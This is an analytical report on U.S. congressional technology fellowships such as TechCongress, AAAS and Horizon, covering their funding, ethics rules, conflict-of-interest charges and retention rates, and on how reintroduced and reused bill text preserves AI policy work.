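Fellows do much the same work as other congressional staff. TechCongress tells applicants they will report to a senior aide, such as the legislative director, and the daily work is mostly research, memos, letters and preparation for hearings and meetings. Nine of the 15 portfolios TechCongress listed for 2026 mention AI. The fellow with Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, covers AI for national security. The fellow with Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, covers AI and the future of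 work, and also helps the office use AI to keep track of information.

At the end of the term, the fellow leaves, renews if the programme allows it, or takes a staff job. By the end of 2025, 35 of about 130 TechCongress fellows had become congressional staff, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025).

### Four programmes compared

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, runs the oldest of these programmes and has sent scientists into government since 1973. It works with more than 30 partner organizations, mostly scientific societies. The partners choose and pay their own fellows, and AAAS helps to place them, according to *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* (2018) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

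The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, runs the newest programme. The foundation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* describes eight weeks of lunches, dinners and reading for people who mostly have policy jobs already, so the programme is not a placement fellowship. The foundation has since renamed the programme the Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship.

| Programme | First fellows | Size | Who pays the fellows | Length | Party balance |
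|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS | 1973 | Roughly 30 a year in Congress, 2008–2018 | Partner societies pay their own | One year | – |
| TechCongress | 2016 | 15 placed in 2026 | TechCongress, from grants | About a year | 8 with Democrats, 6 with Republicans, 1 unclear (2026) |
| Horizon | 2022 | More than 100 fellows and alumni by 2026 | Horizon, from grants | 12 months, renewable | 9 with Republicans, 6 with Democrats (2025) |
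| Foundation for American Innovation | 2025 | 20 in summer 2026 | Their employers; the foundation offers $1,500 | Eight weeks, part-time | For conservatives |

TechCongress says that equal numbers of its fellows join Democratic and Republican offices. Its 2026 list is close to an even split, though it names no party for one fellow, who is with the House Appropriations Committee.

The conservative programme may prove better at keeping knowledge in Congress, though it teaches less. Of the 38 fellows and alumni it lists, 15 worked in congressional offices, including a legislative director and the general counsel of the Senate Commerce Committee. They already have jobs on the Hill, so they don't need to find one when the course ends. But two or three hours a week for eight weeks won't make anyone a technologist.

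The programmes also overlap. Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes* profiles a 2025 graduate who joined the House Energy and Commerce Committee as a Horizon fellow. The same person appears on the conservative programme's list for that summer. Horizon has granted $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Impala's database entry *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

Critics focus on Horizon's own funding. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a grantmaker that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna finance, started the fellowship in 2022 with almost $3 million. Tax filings show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The largest funder was the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, which gave $11.8 million in 2023, or 39 percent of the total.

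### The legal basis

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) both cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 to explain why outsiders may pay people who work in Congress. The act lets federal agencies exchange staff temporarily with state governments, universities and certain nonprofits.

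The Act does not clearly cover senators' offices. Its definition of "Federal agency", in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, includes executive agencies, military departments, the courts and several legislative-branch bodies, such as the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden, but not the House, the Senate, their committees or members' offices. The Office of Personnel Management may add "other similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal staff is not much like the agencies listed. The Act is a natural basis for placing a fellow in the Pentagon, but permission to place one in Congress comes from each chamber's own rules.

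The House bans "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money that tops up a member's official budget. In 1977 a House ethics committee decided that free labour also counts as private money, but it made an exception for fellowships and internships that mainly educate the participant and give no undue advantage to special interests. Under the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for them. A fellow must not do work that brings the sponsor any direct or indirect benefit, apart from what the fellow learns. In one of the manual's examples, a drug company's scientist may spend a year with the Science Committee on company pay if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

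The manual defines a fellow as someone on a mid-career programme who is still paid their usual salary by a sponsoring employer. That fits the drug company's scientist better than a Horizon fellow, whose salary comes from the fellowship itself. The manual's looser definition of an intern, who may take pay from a "sponsoring entity", may fit Horizon fellows better.

Senate rules cover fellows more plainly. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021) says a fellow is anyone who works in the Senate on a fellowship from an outside body such as a foundation. The supervising senator decides whether the programme is mainly educational. Rule 41 (U.S. Senate, *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*) requires fellows who work full-time for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The supervisor must also report who pays the fellow, and how much,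 at the start of the fellowship, every quarter and at the end.

Both chambers permit these arrangements because they educate the fellow, but offices want fellows for what they already know. Tim Stretton of POGO told the House's modernization committee that the purpose is the fellow's education, "not to provide free labor for congressional offices", in testimony published as *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*. TechCongress says it exists to help Congress meet its demand for technical expertise. Most technology fellowships would have trouble passing the educational test if anyone enforced it strictly.

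Hardly anyone enforces the rules. POGO compared the AAAS alumni directory with the Senate's files and found that 42 percent of 230 Senate fellows from 2008 to 2018 had filed at least one of the two required forms, and 30 percent had filed both. The forms were on paper, in an office that researchers had to visit. When Stretton testified, the House kept no records of fellows. Its ethics manual states that House rules technically can't be enforced against people who are not House employees.

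### What fellows have worked on

The best evidence that a fellow worked on a bill is a member of Congress saying so, which has happened for a few fellows. The clearest case does not involve AI. In April 2016 Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked Benjamin Reinke by name for months of work on a large energy bill. Reinke was a fellow of the American Nuclear Society, an AAAS partner, which paid him $60,000 that year. He had already written on the society's blog that he was working on the bill and its amendments. The society had lobbied for a nuclear measure that the Senate added to the bill. POGO considers the arrangement an apparent breach of Senate rules, though it does not accuse the society of planting a fellow to advance the measure.

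For AI, the closest evidence of fellows' influence on legislation is what host offices told Politico in 2023. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its Horizon fellow had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds chip factories and research, including some on AI. The House Science Committee said its fellow helped advance the committee's AI priorities under the direction of policy staff. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do with AI policy. These statements show that fellows worked on policy, but they don't connect any fellow to a particular clause of legislation.

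TechCongress says its fellows helped organize the Senate hearing with OpenAI's Sam Altman, helped draft a House report on technology monopolies, and drove the enactment of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act. The first claim is plausible because TechCongress lists Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, as a host. The third is harder to accept because the law passed in 2021 with almost no opposition in either chamber, though someone still had to draft it.

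In other cases, the evidence shows only that fellows were present. In 2023 a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI was working for Blumenthal while the senator was proposing to require companies to get licences to develop advanced AI. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with that plan. Photographs show two Horizon fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI that September.

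### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. It would have amended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final law that December. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow. While the fellow was there, before the bill was introduced, his office and that of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote letters raising concerns about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. The Washington Examiner reported all this and asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, but the office did not respond.

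The fellow probably had some involvement with the subject, since export controls on chips are technical, personal offices are small, and a senator who takes a technology fellow presumably wants help with technology. But whether the fellow worked on the bill matters less than whether Banks would have introduced it anyway, and he probably would have. He had sat on the House select committee on China before entering the Senate, and national security hawks favour such controls for their own reasons. The fellow most likely helped with something the senator already wanted, though this is a guess.

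Even full compliance with Senate disclosure rules would not settle whether a fellow worked on a particular bill. Rule 41 covers who pays the fellow and how much, so an honest report on Banks's fellow would name Horizon and a salary but would not have to mention a bill.

### The conflict-of-interest charge

Politico made the charge against Horizon in October 2023, quoting Stretton as saying that the AI industry was inserting its staffers into Congress, where they might write the laws that govern it. The Examiner repeated the charge and the quotation two years later, so the two articles are not independent evidence for it. The charge depends on several premises, some much better supported than others.

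Donors with strong views on AI, including Open Philanthropy, pay for much of Horizon's work. Open Philanthropy has long worried that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and it is close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Zwetsloot replied that Horizon has run independently since its launch and turns away donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. That policy would exclude a company that wanted a tax break, but not a donor who wants Washington to take AI catastrophe more seriously, because such a donor never has to ask for anything specific.

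The claim that these donors stand to make money is weaker. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on the company's board. But Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy, and the $30 million Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017 was a grant that brought it no shares. People also disagree about whether regulation would raise or lower the companies' profits. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench the few firms able to get a licence. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, answered that rules aimed at the most advanced models would impose costs on OpenAI and Anthropic that smaller rivals would escape. The GAIN AI Act would have benefited the companies more clearly, by giving American AI companies, including Anthropic, priority over foreign buyers for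 chips. Even in that case, the money passes from a company through a donor and a nonprofit before it reaches a fellow, whereas the House manual's example concerns a scientist whose own employer stands to gain.

It is unclear whether the fellows share their donors' opinions. Horizon says that it doesn't screen for ideology and that its fellows hold varied views. A person close to the institute told the Examiner that some are sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments. However, Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the programme was open to people who shared its concern with worldwide catastrophes, though it added that it valued ideological diversity. That language later disappeared from Horizon's description of the programme. Even if Horizon doesn't screen for ideology, as may well be true, its pool could still be lopsided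 because people who already worry about AI are more likely to apply. A survey of fellows' opinions on entry would help answer the question.

Horizon's strongest reply is that host offices direct the fellows' work, and the offices that answered Politico's questions supported this. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said his fellow always worked under senior aides. But Zwetsloot also argues that government needs fellows because it lacks people who understand the technology. An office without that expertise can decide what its fellow works on, but it can't easily tell when the fellow's technical advice is slanted.

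The Senate rule that POGO quotes bars fellows from working on issues related to the interests of the "individual company or industry" that funds them. Horizon is neither a company nor an industry, and neither Politico nor the Examiner identified a bill from which Horizon itself would profit. The American Nuclear Society's fellow is a much clearer conflict of interest than anything they found at Horizon.

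The critics do establish that the public can't see where the money comes from. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure and asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC funding foreign policy aides through an apparently independent foundation. A Senate form that correctly names Horizon does not mention Moskovitz, nor would it name the clients of the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which has passed millions to Horizon from donors it need not name. POGO showed with its own fellowship in 2018 and 2019 that a sponsor can do better. It published each stipend, limited its conversations with fellows to employment matters, and had them agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO.

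Host offices also have a more immediate reason to care who funds their fellows, because Trump administration officials have been attacking effective altruism by name. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Department of War post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". By 2025 Horizon had placed more fellows with Republicans in Congress than with Democrats, and those Republican offices now risk embarrassment if they take another. A member who wants an AI specialist without that controversy can recruit one directly, as Nathaniel Moran is doing.

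## Whether fellows stay in government after their placement

A fellow who leaves Congress after a year takes their knowledge with them, as a departing aide does. How much fellowships add to institutional memory therefore depends largely on how many fellows take permanent jobs afterwards and how long they keep them. The programmes' own figures for the share of fellows who stay in government range from about a quarter to more than nine-tenths, and one outside count of similar programmes is lower still. The figures differ mostly because they count different things.

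### The published figures

By December 2025, 35 of the 130 fellows TechCongress had placed (27 percent) had become congressional staff. This is almost certainly a running total, not a count of current staff, although TechCongress described the 35 as alumni "serving as staffers". In June 2025 it had reported 30 fellows who had "converted to full-time Hill staffers", and the December figure is those 30 plus five new hires. If all 35 still worked in Congress, none of the fellows hired as staff would have left since the first fellows arrived in 2016.

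Horizon's figure is much higher and much vaguer. More than 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time roles "in policy and government", according to the call for applicants that Binghamton University reprints. A 2025 version on the jobs site Rise made the same claim about "our dozens of alumni". In *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a job advertisement, Horizon says only that "a large majority" stay in policy and public service careers. Horizon also places fellows in think tanks, so a fellow who spends a year at the Carnegie Endowment and then takes a job there presumably counts as a success without having worked in government.

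Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, reviewed Horizon when it had placed about 50 fellows. All the fellows who had finished were still in policy and public service roles. Founders Pledge recommended Horizon to donors but warned that it was too early to judge the effect on careers.

The AAAS programme has had far longer to find out whether its fellows stay in government, and it has 4,645 alumni, according to AAAS's *Program History*. But its published survey results don't show how many work in government. AAAS's *About Alumni* reports that 76 percent continued to advocate for a specific policy and 88 percent gained lasting professional connections. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) says that "many remain in the policy arena".

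The closest figure to a retention rate for AAAS's congressional fellows is about twenty years old. Physics Today's *Congressional fellows bridge science and policy* reported that, over the years, roughly a third had stayed in policy, a third had returned to academia and a third had gone elsewhere. "Policy" was loosely defined there too. Two of the 2005–06 fellows had gone to a research institute in Virginia, and another had taken a second fellowship, at the Forest Service.

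Technology fellowships in the executive branch and local government have better outside evaluations. Researcher Sarah Schacht traced 438 people who were fellows between 2011 and 2019 in Code for America, Fuse Corps or the federal Presidential Innovation Fellows. Only 76 (17 percent) were still in government two jobs after the fellowship, according to FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*. About 20 percent had become government vendors within two years.

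For the Presidential Innovation Fellows alone, Schacht's figure was 20 percent. In 2018 the programme's acting director told FedScoop that agencies had directly hired about 46 of its 122 fellows, or 38 percent. Both figures could be right, because a fellow who was hired by an agency in 2014 and left in 2016 would count towards the higher figure but probably not the lower one.

| Programme | Figure | What counts as staying | When |
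|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress | 35 of 130 (27%) | Became full-time congressional staff | Any time from 2016 to 2025 |
| Horizon | Over 90% | Full-time role in policy or government | After the fellowship, no date given |
| AAAS, congressional fellows | About a third | Stayed in policy | No date given; reported soon after 2006 |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows, own count | 46 of 122 (38%) | An agency hired the fellow directly | Any time from 2012 to 2018 |
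| Presidential Innovation Fellows, Schacht's count | 20% | Still in government | Two jobs later |

### How one cohort can yield five different rates

Suppose 15 fellows finish their year in Congress. Four join the congressional staff, two go to federal agencies, five go to think tanks, three return to technology companies, and one cannot be traced. The share staying in Congress is 4 of 15, or 27 percent, and the share staying in government is 6 of 15, or 40 percent. The share in "policy and public service", which includes the think tanks, is 11 of 15, or 73 percent, and it rises to 79 percent if the programme excludes the untraced fellow. Three years later, two of the four congressional staff have left, and the share in Congress is 13 percent.

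Self-reporting probably also inflates the retention figures, because programmes hear more from alumni who stay in Washington and come to events than from those who leave the field. Schacht used LinkedIn and résumé websites, which may have produced an undercount instead. A surprising number of former fellows could not be traced within a year, and some may have been working quietly in an agency.

The narrowest definition of staying in government is the most useful for AI legislation, because a former fellow at a think tank can help only the offices that know to call. TechCongress founder Travis Moore takes the same view, saying in Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) that expertise "needs to live in-house".

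### What fellows would have done anyway

None of these figures shows what the fellows would have done without a fellowship. People who apply to Horizon already want to work on policy, and some of those it rejects find policy jobs anyway.

The best evidence on whether fellows stay in government comes from other programmes. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) followed 2,141 finalists for four American public-service fellowships, including the federal Presidential Management Fellows programme. Some became fellows, while others received no offer or no placement. The study compared how government employment changed in each group after the application. This removes the effect of lasting differences between the groups, such as fellows having always been keener on public service, but not of differences that appear at the moment of selection, for instance if some finalists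 missed a placement because they had found a better job.

Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than unsuccessful finalists to hold a government job in the year after the fellowship. The gap then narrowed but remained eight years after the programme began. This is strong evidence that fellowships can change careers. But 57 percent of the unsuccessful finalists also worked in government at some point, so a high rate of government employment among fellows is, by itself, weak evidence of a fellowship's effect.

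With a baseline like that, Horizon and TechCongress look closer. If 57 percent of Horizon's rejected finalists ended up in policy or government, the fellowship would account for about 33 of its 90 percentage points. Technologists whom TechCongress rejects are much less likely to join a House office on a policy aide's pay. If 5 percent did, the fellowship would account for 22 of its 27 points. Neither baseline comes from the programmes' own applicants, and the real ones could be quite different. Both organizations presumably have lists of their finalists, so they could make this comparison themselves.

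### Where the 2025 fellows went

TechCongress named the five 2025 fellows who took staff jobs, so readers can check both who employs them and what subjects they work on. The table compares those jobs with the original placements TechCongress announced earlier in the year.

| Placement as a fellow | Staff job | AI in the new portfolio? |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Mike Rounds: AI and science policy | Policy advisor to Senator Cynthia Lummis | Yes, with export controls and data centre permits |
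| Senate Homeland Security Committee, minority: cybersecurity, critical infrastructure | Technical policy advisor, same committee | Yes, with quantum technology and procurement |
| Representative Jan Schakowsky: privacy, autonomous vehicles, AI in health care | Legislative assistant, same office | Not by name, but "emerging technologies" |
| House Foreign Affairs Committee, majority: export controls | Professional staff member, same committee | Not by name, but export controls on new technology |
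| Representative John McGuire: defence technology, cybersecurity, trade | Legislative assistant, same office | No |

Five of the 14 fellows (36 percent) took staff jobs, which is above the programme's long-run rate. Of the eight who had AI in their portfolios as fellows, two took staff jobs, compared with three of the other six. This would fit with outside employers competing hardest for people who know AI, but with only 14 fellows the difference could easily be chance. Only one of the eight still has AI listed by name.

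In 2025 Lummis's office hosted a fellow who worked on AI and competition policy and is not among the five. The office then hired the fellow who had been covering AI for Rounds. The hire meant that Lummis still had an AI specialist, but Rounds lost someone who knew his office's work.

Some of these jobs may be short. Lummis, Schakowsky and Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Homeland Security Committee, all leave Congress in January 2027. Fong and colleagues found that most of a retiring member's staff leave Congress by the end of the following year.

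### The 2018 evaluation of TechCongress

TechCongress has long judged its success mainly by whether host offices hire technologists. Shorr (2018) explains in his evaluation, *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, that the program aims to show offices what a technologist can do so that they create permanent posts for them. He interviewed five current fellows, five former fellows and seven of their supervisors. By then, two fellows had become permanent staff, with Senators Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz, and both were among the former fellows he interviewed.

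Shorr's evaluation can't show whether the programme works, because it had no comparison group. Shorr wrote that the project did not focus on judging performance, and took the programme's success as evident from its placements, its reputation and the satisfaction of fellows and offices.

The interviews tell us more about what fellows learn and why offices hire than about whether fellows stay. Seven of the ten fellows had used letters from members to agencies or companies to get something done, and six had worked on hearings, but only two had worked on bills. A fellow who leaves after a year will often know a lot about questioning a company but little about why a draft bill failed. Fellows and supervisors said that people were just becoming effective at about the time the fellowship ended.

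One supervisor expected Congress to hire more people for their technical expertise as press coverage of technology grew, "because politicians naturally chase the news". If so, retention figures from 2025 or 2026 may overstate how many fellows will stay in government once attention to AI falls.

### About a dozen former fellows at a time

If the group's size is stable, the number of former TechCongress fellows working for Congress at any moment equals the number who join each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay. The 2026 cohort has 15 fellows. If 27 percent take staff jobs, about four join each year. If they stay for 3.1 years, the average that Furnas and LaPira found for congressional staff, the group has 12 or 13 members (15 × 0.27 × 3.1 ≈ 12.6).

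The average stay is the least certain input, because 3.1 years is how long the surveyed staff had already served, which may differ from the full length of a stay. Technologists may also leave sooner than other aides. An average stay of two years would give a group of about 8, and five years would give about 20. The 2025 cohort's higher rate of 36 percent, combined with the original 3.1 years, gives about 17, so all of these estimates are well below 35.

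Congress has 535 voting members, so a dozen former TechCongress fellows on staff is roughly one for every 43 offices. That ratio overstates their presence in members' offices, because two of the five who stayed in 2025 work for committees. If that split is typical, seven or eight members' offices employ a former fellow, or about one in 70. If two in five former fellows cover AI by name, Congress as a whole has about five with AI in their job description. Congress hosts 15 current fellows at a time, more than the number of former fellows on staff.

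The contribution still isn't negligible, since the two committee jobs may matter more than the other three together. Experienced staff seem to help committee chairs much more than they help ordinary members. But the fellows preserve little institutional memory. The same average stay implies that, of four fellows who joined the staff in January 2024, after attention peaked in 2023, one or two would still have been there in September 2026.

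Horizon and AAAS also send fellows to Congress. In AAAS's 2025–26 class, 38 of the 148 fellows went there, six of them as part of an AI cohort. The same calculation can't be done for either programme without a count of how many fellows become congressional staff.

### Fellows in agencies after the cuts of 2025

Most AAAS fellows go to executive agencies, including 102 in the 2025–26 class. A permanent agency job used to be safer than one in Congress, where an election can close an office, but it became riskier in 2025, especially for new employees. Former fellows hired by an agency usually start on probation, with weak protection against dismissal. In February 2025, the Trump administration fired thousands of probationary workers at science agencies, including more than 1,000 at the Department of Energy and around 1,200 at the National Institutes of Health, according to AIP's *The Week of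 Feb 17, 2025* (2025).

The Department of Energy had 116 employees in the physical sciences with less than a year of service in 2024 and 12 in 2025, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026). The government redacted the length of service of more than 200 employees in 2025, so the true number could be much higher. Across the government, about 154,000 people, 7 percent of the workforce, accepted an offer to resign, according to Eos' *State of the Science Federal Workforce* (2026). These counts don't separate former fellows from other employees.

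Serving fellows often work for someone other than the agency that hosts them, so the rules on probation did not apply to them, but they still need a host. A contractor employed the 133 AAAS fellows who served at the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) between 2018 and 2022, according to its final report to the agency. In 2020–21, the 28 host offices that answered an optional survey rated the fellows' impact 4.79 out of 5 on average. The administration closed USAID in 2025, and whatever the fellows had taught their colleagues there was lost with it. AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* does not list the agency among the 2026–27 placements.

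The director of the AAAS programme wrote that the upheaval was affecting current fellows, the incoming cohort and alumni, according to AAAS's *Mar-Apr 2025* (2025). It is hard to tell how much the programme shrank. AAAS lists 281 fellows in its 2024–25 class and 148 in the following year's, but the larger number probably includes fellows in their second year. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Rashada Alexander Prepares the Next Generation of Science Policy Leaders*, the director says there are 150 to 200 new fellows a year. If the 148 are all new fellows, the class was only slightly smaller than usual.

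President Trump ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, one of the four that Linos and colleagues studied, by executive order on 19 February 2025, the week finalists were due to be notified, according to Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025). Linos told the Harvard Kennedy School that ending such a programme makes government look like an unreliable employer and can put off applicants for years.

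Linos and colleagues measured the eight-year effect over a period when agency jobs were more secure, so fellows who finished in 2025 or later will probably stay in government at lower rates. Horizon's figure might not reflect this drop, because a former fellow who loses an agency job and moves to a think tank still works in policy.

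## Reintroduced and reused bill text as a store of AI policy work

When aides and fellows leave Congress, they take what they know with them, but the bills they worked on stay on Congress.gov. Even a bill that failed preserves much of its drafters' work. Its definitions show which systems they meant to cover, its exceptions often reflect an objection someone raised, and its amendments to existing law show which agency they thought could enforce it.

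Bill text mostly leaves out the reasons for its provisions. The first Algorithmic Accountability Act, from 2019, would have covered companies with more than $50 million a year in receipts, and smaller ones that held data on over a million people. The drafters may have chosen those thresholds to spare start-ups or to win over a cosponsor, but a reader can't tell which from the bill.

### The career drafters

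Attorneys in the House and Senate Offices of the Legislative Counsel, who draft for both parties, sometimes do know the reasons. According to *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025), the House office had 73 attorneys in April 2025, with an average of 12.1 years' experience, far more than most aides have.

Both offices divide the work by area of law. The Senate office assigns each request to an attorney who specializes in the relevant area, according to the Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Legislative Drafting*. This helps with subjects that fall within one area, such as tax. But AI bills amend consumer protection law, export controls and energy law, among others, so each office's knowledge of them is probably spread among several attorneys.

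The House office also has a large store of work that the public never sees. In the 118th Congress it prepared 30,494 bills, while members introduced only 10,564. At least 19,900 drafts were never introduced, though some were probably versions of the same proposal. The office recently upgraded its document system to keep drafts and clients' emails together, and that file may be the best record of why an abandoned AI clause changed.

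The attorneys' duty of confidentiality prevents them from sharing that file with other offices. But an attorney can presumably still warn the next client that a definition will be hard to enforce, without revealing who tried it before.

Burke told House appropriators that the office had lost institutional knowledge, since average experience had fallen from 15.5 years in 2018. That average is misleading, because the attorneys' combined experience has risen from about 730 years, when there were 47 of them, to about 880. The loss is among the longest-serving attorneys, as the share with 30 or more years of service fell from 19 to 9 percent.

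Replacing these veterans is slow. New attorneys serve a two-year apprenticeship, typically under two senior colleagues, and four attorneys who left in 2023 took 52 years of drafting experience with them (Ballou, 2024, *Statement of E. Wade Ballou, Jr., Legislative Counsel*). The office has since rehired four former attorneys, who need no training and can train others.

### How to measure shared wording

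Text reuse is the appearance of the same or nearly the same wording in different bills, and a computer can measure it in several ways. Take two invented clauses:

- a developer shall report an incident within 72 hours
- a developer shall promptly report an incident within 48 hours

The simplest measure, the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of items the texts share by the number of different items in both. The clauses share eight of 11 words, which gives 0.73. They share only three of 12 three-word sequences, which gives 0.25, because every small change breaks several sequences. Sequences are the stricter test, since two bills on the same subject will share many words by chance.

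Smith–Waterman local alignment, which Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published in 1981 for comparing genetic sequences, tolerates small edits better. It finds the stretch of one text that best matches a stretch of the other and ignores whatever lies on either side. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2015), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, applied it to bills, comparing them character by character. A matching character scores 2 and a mismatch costs 1. Where one text has extra characters, the gap costs 5 to open and 0.5 for each character in it. The algorithm fills in a grid with the rule

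H(i, j) = max{0, H(i−1, j−1) + w, E(i, j), F(i, j)}

H(i, j) is the best score of any alignment that ends at character i of the first text and character j of the second, and w is 2 for a match or −1 for a mismatch. E and F are the best scores for alignments that end in a gap in one text or the other. For example, E(i, j) is the larger of E(i, j−1) − 0.5, which extends a gap, and H(i, j−1) − 5.5, which opens one. The zero lets an alignment start afresh after a bad stretch. For the two clauses, counting spaces as characters, the best alignment runs from end to end:

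| Stretch | Points | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| "a developer shall " (18 matches) | +36 | 36 |
| "promptly " (gap of 9) | −9.5 | 26.5 |
| "report an incident within " (26 matches) | +52 | 78.5 |
| "72" against "48" (2 mismatches) | −2 | 76.5 |
| " hours" (6 matches) | +12 | 88.5 |

The score measures wording, not legal effect. Cutting the deadline by a day lowers the score by two points. Inserting "not" after "shall" would reverse the clause's meaning but lower the score by only seven points.

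Wilkerson and colleagues would not have scored this pair. Comparing all 119,704 sections of the bills from 2009 and 2010 would have meant 7.2 billion pairs, so they scored only the 1.6 million pairs that shared at least five ten-word sequences. They then set a cutoff score of 1,046, which requires at least 523 matching characters, or very roughly 90 words. A one-sentence requirement to install a shutdown switch could be copied from bill to bill without reaching that cutoff.

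### Dead bills inside new laws

Their main test was the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Its official history is almost useless for tracing where the text came from, because the Senate took a House bill about mortgages for service members and replaced the contents. Of the law's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 bills that members had introduced earlier in the same Congress (the article's closing discussion gives 232 bills). Only four of those bills became law themselves. Republicans sponsored about a quarter of the 204, although every Republican voted against the final act.

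These numbers depend on telling a shared proposal from standard legal phrasing. Three readers judged a sample of 3,400 matches by hand. The cutoff caught 97 percent of the shared ideas they identified, but 35 percent of the matches it flagged were wrong. Most of the errors were boilerplate, such as clauses requiring a report to Congress. The readers coded another 2,000 matches to improve the filter before the main analysis, so the final error rate should be lower.

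The method also can't show who influenced whom. The health law is an easier case than most because its text appeared late, so the sponsors of earlier bills could hardly have copied it. An ordinary bill circulates for months, and other members may borrow from it before it passes.

The study's greater limitation as evidence about institutional memory is its time span. All the bills came from a single Congress, so it shows that wording can outlast a failed bill, but not that it can outlast a change of Congress or several years of public indifference. The sections on nursing homes did have a longer history. They matched a 2009 bill by Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had worked on the subject since chairing the Senate's committee on aging from 1997 to 2000. But Grassley was still in the Senate to file the bill when health reform came up, so the text did not have to survive without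 him.

Whole bills are reused too. In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson (2019) looked over two decades for "hitchhikers", complete bills that became law as part of another bill in the same Congress. About half of all bills that became law were hitchhikers, according to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. Counting them doubled the number of members with at least one success. The 2019 study also found that more Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own. An AI proposal therefore has a better chance than its own progress in committee suggests, provided that somebody is watching for a larger bill to attach it to. The sponsors of the GAIN AI Act tried to attach it to the annual defence bill and nearly succeeded.

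Eatough and Preece (2024), in *Crediting Invisible Work*, followed text from one Congress to the next. They compared sections of House bills from 1989 to 2015 and found 17,013 cases in which a section from one member's failed bill appeared in a bill sponsored by another member. In an average Congress, a House member sponsored 0.4 laws, and text from the member's failed bills contributed to 0.24 laws sponsored by others. These averages mix reuse within a Congress with reuse years later, and the method (an estimate of the Jaccard coefficient) ignores word order, so some matches may be coincidental. Even so, copying from failed bills is clearly a normal part of lawmaking.

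### Which bills come back

Most members who want to revive a bill file it again. *Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House* (2025) used text reuse to identify such bills from 2003 to 2023. Members were more likely to refile a bill that had attracted many cosponsors, especially early ones and ones on the relevant committee. Public and media attention also raised the odds. This is awkward for AI policy, because a bill from a year of intense attention will probably return at least once, but one that a single office wrote in a quiet year is less likely to.

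*The Legislative Recycling Bin* (González-Aller, 2018) found that House bills with a history in other Congresses were less likely to succeed between 1979 and 2015. That is little reason not to refile, since the easy bills pass the first time and the hard ones come back. Members also refile for reasons other than passing a law, as the paper's case study of a health equity bill found.

### AI bills since 2019

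The Algorithmic Accountability Act has the longest history of the main AI bills. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced it in April 2019. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to require companies to assess their automated decision systems for accuracy, bias and privacy risks. In February 2022 they introduced a much fuller version, which focused on decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It would also have required companies to send summaries of their assessments to the commission and created a public repository. They reintroduced the bill in 2023 and 2025 with the same basic design.

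The heaviest rewriting came nine months before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field were paying attention, so the sponsors had a detailed bill ready when attention peaked in 2023. The bill concerns discrimination more than catastrophe, but it is the best AI example of a proposal improving while attention was low. It is weaker evidence of where the knowledge was kept, because the same three members sponsored all four versions and their offices may have kept the reasoning along with the text.

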